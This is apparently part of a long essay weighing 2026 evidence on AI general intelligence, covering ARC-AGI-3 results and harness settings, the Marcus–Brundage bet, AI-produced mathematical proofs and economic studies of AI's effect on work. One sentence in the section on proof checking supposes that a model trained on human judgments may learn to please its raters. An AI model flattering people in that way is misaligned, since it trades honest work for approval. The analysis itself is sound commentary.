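The foundation now uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface, while the other uses each model provider's own memory features. The most recent standard-harness scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest come from *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
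|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The March score was the highest at launch. Chen and colleagues considered models of this generation, with their gold-medal results at olympiads, clear cases of general intelligence. Yet the models could hardly play games that successful human testers typically finished in about eight minutes. This supports the response's claim about flexibility better than any study it cited in February. The standard harness held the models back, but even if better settings had tripled their scores, as they later did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best would have reached only 1.5%.

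Six months later, however, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the same test, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model ran at maximum effort with its provider's settings. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI could finish the games. The result is also relevant to the essay's argument about slow learning, because the games were new to both the model and the people, and the model learned from less experience.

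The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need so much computing power, could fairly object that the score doesn't reflect this cost.

### What the harness changed

OpenAI found two problems with the standard harness when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in July. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and their brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, with less and less of the evidence.

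OpenAI turned on two settings already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The foundation then tested Astra with and without these settings, at several levels of reasoning effort.

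| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures come from different effort levels, but this hardly matters because effort made almost no difference with the provider's settings. In the last row, the score nearly tripled even though the model does no private reasoning, so preserving that reasoning can't explain the gain. It presumably came from compaction or some other difference between the two harnesses.

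The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is at most half right. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings in July and scored only 38% on the public games, which are the easier ones, so most of Astra's advantage over it must come from the model. The settings also contain no information about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that people make for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

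An earlier experiment shows why he makes this distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working on three of the public games. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one other game and 0% on another. With it, the model scored 97.1% on the first and still 0% on the second. The harness helped only when a new game suited its designers' strategy. By contrast, Astra's settings raised it to a nearly perfect score across 55 games that the public had never seen.

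The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Without that ability, their success would have depended on writing good notes to themselves. The higher figure is therefore fairer for comparing a model with people, because it measures the model with an ordinary working memory, which customers also get. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, and the foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. Neither harness shows whether a model would remember a game a week later, so GPT-5's score of zero for lasting memory is a separate issue.

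A comparison has to use the same harness for both models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats even a change to the description of an ARC-AGI-3 game as creating a different environment. OpenAI's launch scorecard put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed out, a note on the scorecard estimated that Sol would get about 30% with the newer harness. The improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7% with the older harness, or from roughly 30% to 99.9% with the newer one.

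Both of Astra's scores are high, so the choice between them is less important than the dispute makes it seem. Even the lower score is above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. That estimate is for the public games, which people find easier than the ones Astra played, so the average person would probably score below 48% on those.

### Astra's notes and Marcus's reaction

Astra tracked the games in a shorthand it invented as it played. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed its planned changes to coloured mechanisms in order. In another, its notes recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes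 more precise.

The foundation also tried a harness that let Astra run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and one to predict where patrols would go. A fourth program checked those predictions against what happened. The human testers didn't have these tools, so this run isn't comparable with theirs.

These notes count against the claim by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc that LLMs follow correlations where people use causal models. In the standard harness, Astra's private reasoning disappeared after each move, so it could hardly have scored 62.7% unless its notes held information about how the games worked. A set of rules that predicts the result of an action, and that the system corrects when the prediction fails, is a causal model in any useful sense, even if Astra kept it in its notes rather than in the network.

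In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called the system pretty impressive and, going by several reports, a genuine advance. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds and uses them. But he thought nobody knew how robust the ability was, which he called the key question. He considered success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts but not sceptics had early access, and labelled the whole post very tentative.

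Marcus was right that symbolic models would turn out to be useful. He also notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so it may contain a purpose-built symbolic component. If it doesn't, a network learned to build symbolic models through training. That would support Marcus's theory of what intelligence requires but count against the response's account of what statistical systems can become.

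His conclusion had also become more cautious. In February, he and his co-authors wrote that current systems do not exhibit flexible competence, but by September he wrote only that nobody knew how far Astra's flexible competence extended.

The foundation agrees with Marcus about AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. A new job has none of these. An office's rules are partly unwritten and change, and the person who set the goal may not know exactly what they want.

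### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus also asked whether Astra could make progress on the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Brundage. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. Using a completely separate system for each task would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed.

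The panel is to judge the position at the end of 2027, so any verdict in December 2026 is provisional.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Open: depends on reliability |
| 2. Do the same for a new novel | Open: depends on reliability |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without inventions | Open: depends on accuracy |
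| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong case for turn-based games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Open: depends on accuracy |
| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | Open: depends on the meaning of "bug-free" |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | Open: a matter of taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Open: a matter of taste |
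| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Arguable |
| 10. Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Strong case, subject to a 20-paper test |

The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the second half of task 4 almost exactly, since the puzzles are original and the model has to learn each game as it plays. Commercial games provide some evidence for the first half. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed by looking at the screen, and beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, a sequel is only partly new, and all of these games give the player unlimited time to move, while "almost any new video game" includes games that require quick reactions. A strict judge could still decide that the model falls short of the task, but Marcus's "none" is harder to defend here than for any other task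 on the list.

**Long programs.** Astra built its own game tools, which shows that it can write working software for a problem it has just encountered, but those tools were small. Task 6 is hard as much because the code must be bug-free as because the program is long. Tests can find bugs without proving that none are left, and few human programmers could promise 10,000 lines without one. The judges will have to decide whether "bug-free" means no bugs at all or no more than a good professional would leave.

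The computer-checked proofs of 2026 leave little doubt that AI systems have the ability behind task 10. Marcus and Brundage clarified the test after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording. A system must correctly formalize all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics, relying only on results that formal libraries already contain or that it can reach with limited extra reading. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of a perfect set.

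Accuracy is a similar problem for the obituaries and legal briefs. If a model gets each citation right 99% of the time, all the citations in a 30-citation brief will be right only 74% of the time. But a system that looks up every case before it finishes could do much better, and the terms don't rule out a harness that does this.

For Task 9, Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Few results in mathematics are more famous, but the judges would have to decide whether a proof is a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery and whether Alpöge's part was small enough to count as "little or no human involvement".

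In answering "none", Marcus also applies a different standard from the bet's. Under its terms, a task should not count as a failure merely because nobody has tried it. The criterion is whether AI could do the task at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. For the film task, the lack of a demonstration shows little either way, and the judges could test it in an evening with a new release.

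The bet is better at confirming general intelligence than at ruling it out. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as suited to ordinary adults, two as requiring experts, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. A system that completed every task in the first two groups would have six successes, and Brundage would still need two from the last group to win. Chen and colleagues would call such a system generally intelligent long before it reached eight.

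### Practising for surprises

A test of unfamiliar tasks becomes less novel once developers start preparing for it. The earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks used unique puzzles and kept their test sets secret, so memorised answers were useless. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, developers could still prepare a model by having it invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model would be thoroughly familiar with this kind of puzzle, even though it had never seen the secret ones.

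The foundation believes that this happened to both earlier versions, by design or by accident. Its evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched colours to numbers using ARC's own code, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This shows that the model had seen ARC material in training. Google may not have targeted the test, since the puzzles have been public for years, and the evidence doesn't establish how much the familiarity added to the score.

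The annual contests better show what preparation can achieve. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on that test's public leaderboard. A network that small is a specialist that nobody would call generally intelligent.

Contestants have since made progress on ARC-AGI-3 too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an openly available model on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Frieder did not train the system on the test games, and credits the result to many separate choices in design and training. The agents still had to work out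 each game themselves, but a good part of the score is due to Frieder teaching them how to approach the task.

The foundation tried to protect the newer test by publishing only 25 games and making the secret ones harder and different in kind. It also keeps specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard "to the extent possible". Outsiders can't tell whether a company has trained a model on thousands of its own grid games, and the foundation's report on Astra doesn't settle the question. The speed of the rise is a reason for suspicion, and so is the fact that the leading models of three companies all reached 97% or more within about ten weeks.

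Playing hundreds of unfamiliar games can still make someone better at exploring, guessing what designers want and dropping a bad theory, and some of that skill should carry over to other new situations. Marcus uses "robustness" to mean how much carries over, and testing on more grid games can't measure that.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Its first scores will be informative because nobody will have had time to prepare models for the test. But leading models are likely to score badly at first, however flexible they have become, because the foundation designs each version to measure what AI still can't do as efficiently as people. Tasks chosen by people who didn't know which ones are hard for AI would be a fairer sample of unfamiliar tasks.

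## Mathematical proofs as evidence

Unlike an unfamiliar game, which its designer knows how to win, an open problem in mathematics has no known solution. A model that solves one therefore can't have memorised the proof unless it was published long ago and forgotten, an exception that mattered a great deal in early 2026.

Chen and colleagues count new theorems in their expert tier. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give two reasons for setting such results aside, using the Erdős problems as their example. The first is that the proofs mainly reflect an ability to "rapidly search, recombine, and iterate over existing techniques", a view they attribute to the mathematician Terence Tao without citing a particular work. The second is that some of the problems were obscure and not deep. Both points were fair in February, but the second no longer applies to the main results, and it is doubtful whether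 recombining techniques should count against flexibility.

### Seven hundred problems in a week

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, published more than 1,500 papers, with problems scattered across them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom started a website to list all the problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom hoped that modern techniques would solve the obscure ones and leave a core hard enough to "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge".

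"Open" on this site means nobody has reported a solution, and nobody has seriously attempted many of the problems. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

For a week in December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open on the list (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose and checked them itself. Mathematicians then graded the ones that passed.

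| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Solutions that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Solutions that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 |

Eight of the 13 good answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solution for five of those, and for the other three it produced an argument that people later discovered in print. The number of new solutions fell from nine to five after experts searched more thoroughly, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a survey from November 2026, puts it at four. Even at five, Aletheia found something new for fewer than one problem in a hundred.

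Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would make a research paper alone, that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students, and that the right expert could have solved any of them easily. One of Aletheia's other answers solved a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another repeated an offhand remark by mathematicians who, in a 1981 paper, seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without credit. They concluded that the problems were open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", a phrase that appears almost word for word in the response.

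The study also contains supporting evidence that the response leaves out. Of the 200 solutions that passed Aletheia's check of its own work and that people could grade, 137 were wrong. Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Most of these misreadings came from ambiguous technical terms, and nobody had told Aletheia the site's conventions for them. In a few other cases, a wording error had made the problem too easy. Still, a human mathematician who solved an Erdős problem in three lines would normally suspect a misunderstanding. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that general intelligence requires error correction, which Aletheia did poorly.

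### Tao's assessments

Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. On 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 728, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Tao called this evidence of a "genuine increase in capability". He added that it fitted a pattern of AI "using existing methods", and that people had proved similar results in similar ways. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce the result and is one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

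Later that month Tao described a trade-off between how much of the work AI did and how difficult or novel the solution was. Proofs that AI found alone were short and mostly followed a standard technique. AI also improved existing solutions, for instance by extending a partial one to the full problem. When people worked closely with AI, which supplied key steps or calculations, they reached "moderately complicated and novel solutions". People still did most of the work on the most difficult papers, and AI helped with tasks such as code and references. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his estimate that one or two per cent of the open problems were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal help.

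The response therefore reports Tao's view of the autonomous proofs accurately, but it omits the increase in capability and a caution that weakens the case against AI. According to The Decoder, Tao thought the trade-off was partly a selection effect. Autonomous systems can attempt hundreds of problems with few resources, so people use them on neglected ones, which tend to have easy solutions. Successes gathered this way provide little evidence about the hardest problem a system could solve. The response also contrasts the proofs with "domain-general" strategies, which goes further than Tao's comparison of AI proofs with earlier proofs.

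### From obscure problems to famous ones

In spring 2026, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem. Physics World reports that the model solved the problem, which mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about arranging points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids, but the model found better ones. Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*.

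To address the problem of obscurity, Bloom then chose 68 Erdős problems for a benchmark introduced in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. He selected problems that were still open in August 2026 and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. Epoch AI now lists 17 of the 68 as solved.

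Results on much more famous problems followed. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model on 372 problems, and withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

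*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems in the release and solved special cases of another 27%. The roughly 234 complete solutions represent about 6% of the problems the model tried, compared with 2 in 700, or 0.3%, for Aletheia. The October problems were also far more prominent. They included 90 from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues put at least three at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40.

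On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a Lean version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The theorem also settles, in every dimension, two other central conjectures of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

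In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post from early December, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Problems that papers mention often tend not to be obscure, so this half of the February argument no longer accounts for the evidence.

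Tao's concerns also changed. In January he warned that many of the problems AI solved had never received much attention. EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026) reports that by October he was saying the release had disrupted junior researchers' ongoing projects.

### Old techniques in new places

The response's other reason, that AI recombines known techniques, held up for longer. As late as 21 May, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were "mostly rehashing" methods from the literature.

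Counterexamples, which can disprove a conjecture without any new theory, account for a minority of AI results in two counts. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Mathematicians who looked at the October papers found both familiar and new mathematics in them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote of the "clever new ideas" in the papers and expected people who understood them to do much more with them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described finding his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory,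 a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in a second paper. He found both papers in the solutions too, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

This is recombination of an existing technique, as the response describes it. It is also what a flexible system is supposed to do under the response's own definition of AGI, which emphasises "transfer under novelty". The model successfully applied a tool from one area to two problems where its inventor had not thought of using it. Sauer introduces the story with a saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. Reusing tricks should therefore not disqualify a system from general intelligence, since most mathematicians do the same.

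Commenters at Leiter Reports had argued over a more technical version of this in February. One held that LLMs only interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between examples they have seen, but admitted that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply. Texts have so many features, this commenter argued, that almost any new text lies outside the range of the training examples in some respect, so nearly everything a model does with it counts as extrapolation.

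A better argument for the response is that the model did not choose its problems. OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems, and people had spent decades deciding that they were worth solving. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, notes that mathematicians also have to "think about what the good conjectures should be". A person who proves other people's conjectures brilliantly is still an excellent mathematician, so this doesn't make the proofs shallow. But the October release is no evidence either way about whether a system can choose a direction when nobody has posed the question, which it would sometimes have to do in an open-ended situation.

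### What Marcus said in October

The day after the release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain", without any generality. He thought the announcement gave almost no way to tell which. The post, which he wrote in a hurry, also reproduced comments by Tao.

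In February, Marcus and his co-authors had criticised the mathematics itself, as obscure problems solved by familiar methods. In October he repeated neither criticism and asked instead how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. They had already raised this concern in February, in a remark about "cross-domain transfer", but now his whole argument rested on it. His conclusion was also weaker. In February they had held that proofs of open problems left their verdict on AGI unchanged, while in October he allowed that such proofs might be a step towards AGI. He was now defending only one of the two conclusions that the February response had failed to separate, namely that AGI has not been shown.

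The new position is stronger because it doesn't depend on the proofs being unimpressive. Only evidence from outside mathematics could refute it, because if the October papers might have "no generality whatsoever", the same could be true of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the architecture, the training or the failure rate. He was wrong about the failure rate, at least roughly, since 372 results from about 4,000 problems means the model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten. He had a good case on the architecture and training. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts OpenAI used and a summary of the model's attempts, and the rest have neither.

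### Why checking makes such a difference

A proof is right or wrong, and Lean can establish which without any human judgment. This helps an AI system in two ways.

A model with a proof checker can try repeatedly and keep only the proofs that pass. As a hypothetical example, if a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 500 attempts and a perfect checker give it a more than 99% chance of finding a correct proof. If the checker also accepts 5% of the wrong attempts, it will pass about 5 correct proofs and 25 faulty ones, so an accepted proof has only a one in six chance of being right. Without a checker, any given proof has a 1% chance of being right. Aletheia's checker also accepted wrong solutions, because it worked in ordinary prose, and fewer than a third of the solutions it accepted were technically correct.

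Checking also helps with training, because a model can learn from its own successful attempts, as with the earlier ARC puzzles. This is presumably what Marcus means by synthetic data. There is no equivalent of Lean for a eulogy, a treaty or a decision about whether to close a hospital ward. People can judge these, but they are slow and they disagree, and a model trained on their judgments may learn to please them.

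Some evidence suggests that the proofs of 2026 didn't come from a narrow theorem-proving machine. Castelvecchi reports that many of the advances came from systems based on general-purpose LLMs "without any special mathematical training". According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, the model behind the unit-distance result was also a general LLM. Price used a commercial chatbot. In the October release, only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, though people outside OpenAI don't know whether the model used Lean during training. Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result at very roughly $100 to $1,000, which is enough for many attempts but not for thousands of agents working in parallel.

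Lean can verify that a mathematical statement is true, but not that it is the statement somebody meant, that it is new, or that it matters. Feng and colleagues spent more time on whether Aletheia had answered the intended question, and whether someone had already answered it, than on whether the proofs were correct. One of its solutions correctly answered a non-trivial problem as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then realised that he had stated the problem wrongly. People make similar judgments about meaning and importance in most other work, and Aletheia did worst at them in January.

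### Whether depth in one field bears on generality

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes work, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue could only play chess, which is why Legg and Hutter ranked it so low, so the comparison is weaker praise for AI than it sounds. If the mathematical systems were similarly narrow, even a deep result like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add very little to the case for general intelligence.

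The systems behind the October results differ from Deep Blue in at least two respects. Chess is one game with one set of rules, whereas the October results range from group theory to theoretical computer science, and a specialist in one of these areas often can't follow a paper in another. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, told Proofs and Prompts that the list covered almost all the major open problems in his field, and he then found more in topology. The systems are also LLMs that can write a letter or explain a tax form, so the proofs aren't needed to show that they can do other things, though it is uncertain how well they do them.

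These results support Chen and colleagues' case for depth. They put revolutionary breakthroughs in their superhuman tier and did not claim in February that LLMs had produced any, which now looks too modest, at least in mathematics. The proofs add much less to their case for breadth, because mathematics was already the domain where their case was strongest. The proofs are also weak evidence about an LLM's other abilities, since GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage.

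There is little evidence that success in mathematics transfers to fields where answers can't be checked. One commenter at Leiter Reports said in February that law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. The explanation offered is that LLMs learn from written judgments, which leave out many of the real reasons for a decision. Nobody in the discussion supplied figures. Success at the ARC-AGI-3 games is a good sign of flexibility, but it doesn't answer Marcus's objection, because a game, like a proof, has a definite test of success.

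The AI systems that write mathematical proofs also write explanations of them, but a computer can check only the proofs. The Decoder reports that in January Tao found an AI-written account of problem 728 "still somewhat clunky", though after several rounds of revision it came close to the standard of a research paper. By October, the proofs had advanced from minor Erdős problems to some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics, but the group theorist Henry Wilton told Proofs and Prompts that month that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". This suggests that explanation has improved more slowly than proof, but the evidence is weak because Wilton had taken only a cursory look and OpenAI, with hundreds of manuscripts to release, may not have put much effort into presentation.

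A direct test would compare a model's performance before and after training on checkable mathematics, using work that has no answer key. Experts could grade legal opinions, lesson plans or historical essays without knowing which version wrote them. The test would also need a third version with the same amount of extra training on other material, in case extra training of any kind improves the work. OpenAI could run this experiment, but outsiders could not when Marcus wrote, because they had the October model's papers but not the model itself.

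## Performance in real work

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can, so a client, an editor or a manager has to decide whether it is good enough. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that LLMs fall short on such work, citing two studies of which job tasks AI could affect, a projection of its effect on productivity, and a report on what companies have gained from it. None of these sources tested an AI system on actual work. Other researchers have, and their results changed a great deal during 2026.

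### Which tasks an LLM could speed up

According to the response, the best AI can reliably do only "a small fraction" of the work in a typical occupation. Its main source is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of American jobs that used a database of 19,265 tasks in about a thousand occupations. Human raters labelled work activities and some of the tasks, and GPT-4 labelled all the tasks. A task counted as "exposed" if access to an LLM would let a worker finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality.

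| What the worker has | Tasks exposed, by human ratings | Tasks exposed, by GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM alone | 15% | 14% |
| An LLM plus software that someone could build around it | 47% | 56% |

These figures are guesses about time saved, although the top row looks like the response's "small fraction". Nobody tested a model on any of the tasks, so the study didn't measure reliability. The raters were the study's authors and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew little about many of the jobs, and they were judging the models of early 2023.

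When Eloundou and colleagues checked their own ratings, they found that a task usually met the threshold if an LLM could do the core of it or nearly all of it. The ratings are therefore a rough guess at ability as well as speed, which supports the response a little. But by the same reasoning, an LLM with suitable software could do the core of about half of all tasks. Eloundou and colleagues give the example that GPT-4 doesn't know what time it is, but "it's easy enough to give it a watch". The agents that companies now sell are LLMs with software.

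The response also cites a 2023 paper by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, which ranks occupations by how much the abilities they require overlap with what language models do. Telemarketers rank first. The ranking doesn't measure what fraction of any job a system can perform, so neither source supports the claim, although it may still have been true.

The more recent *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the same government list of occupations. It found that AI had improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow ones. This is some evidence against the suspicion that progress comes mainly from training for particular tests. But the study included only tasks that an LLM could plausibly attempt, so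 its results also don't show what fraction of a whole job AI can do.

### How Acemoglu reaches 0.66%

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation is short:

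productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving on that work

Acemoglu builds up each part from earlier studies.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, weighted by wages |
| Part of that work which companies could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on that work | 27% | Average of experiments on writing and customer support |
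| Labour's share of total costs | Just over half | Industry data |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6% of work, and multiplying the other two gives a cost saving of about 14.4%. The product of those two results is 0.66%. Acemoglu presented the same calculation in a short article for Fortune (2024), giving the result as about 0.06% a year.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this projection as part of the "real-world evidence", but most of the decade it covers has not happened yet. It also uses the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so the response's evidence on tasks and its evidence on productivity partly overlap.

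The 23% matters most for the argument about intelligence because Acemoglu assumes that people will keep more than three-quarters of the exposed work on grounds of cost, even if a machine could do it well. If all the exposed work were profitable to automate, the estimate would be 2.9%. If, in addition, the exposed share were 50%, close to the study's figure for LLMs with added software, and the cost saving were twice as large, the estimate would be about 14%. These alternatives are hypothetical, but they show how much the result depends on inputs from 2023 and earlier.

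Acemoglu considers even 0.66% too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he lowers the estimate to about 0.5%. The paper also leaves out the possibility that AI will transform scientific research, because this seemed unlikely within ten years. That assumption looks much less safe after the mathematical results of 2026, though a proof doesn't raise productivity by itself.

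### What companies got for their money

The response's last economic source is *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project. The response's reference list wrongly credits the report to a person, "Nanda, M." *The GenAI Divide* concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It based this on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, all carried out in the first half of 2025.

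The figure comes mostly from specialised tools that companies build or buy. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. So a quarter of those that ran a pilot went on to regular use, which is less dramatic than the headline. The sample wasn't random, and the authors looked for a measurable effect on profit within about six months of a pilot, a short time for a large company to change how it works. Employees at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs.

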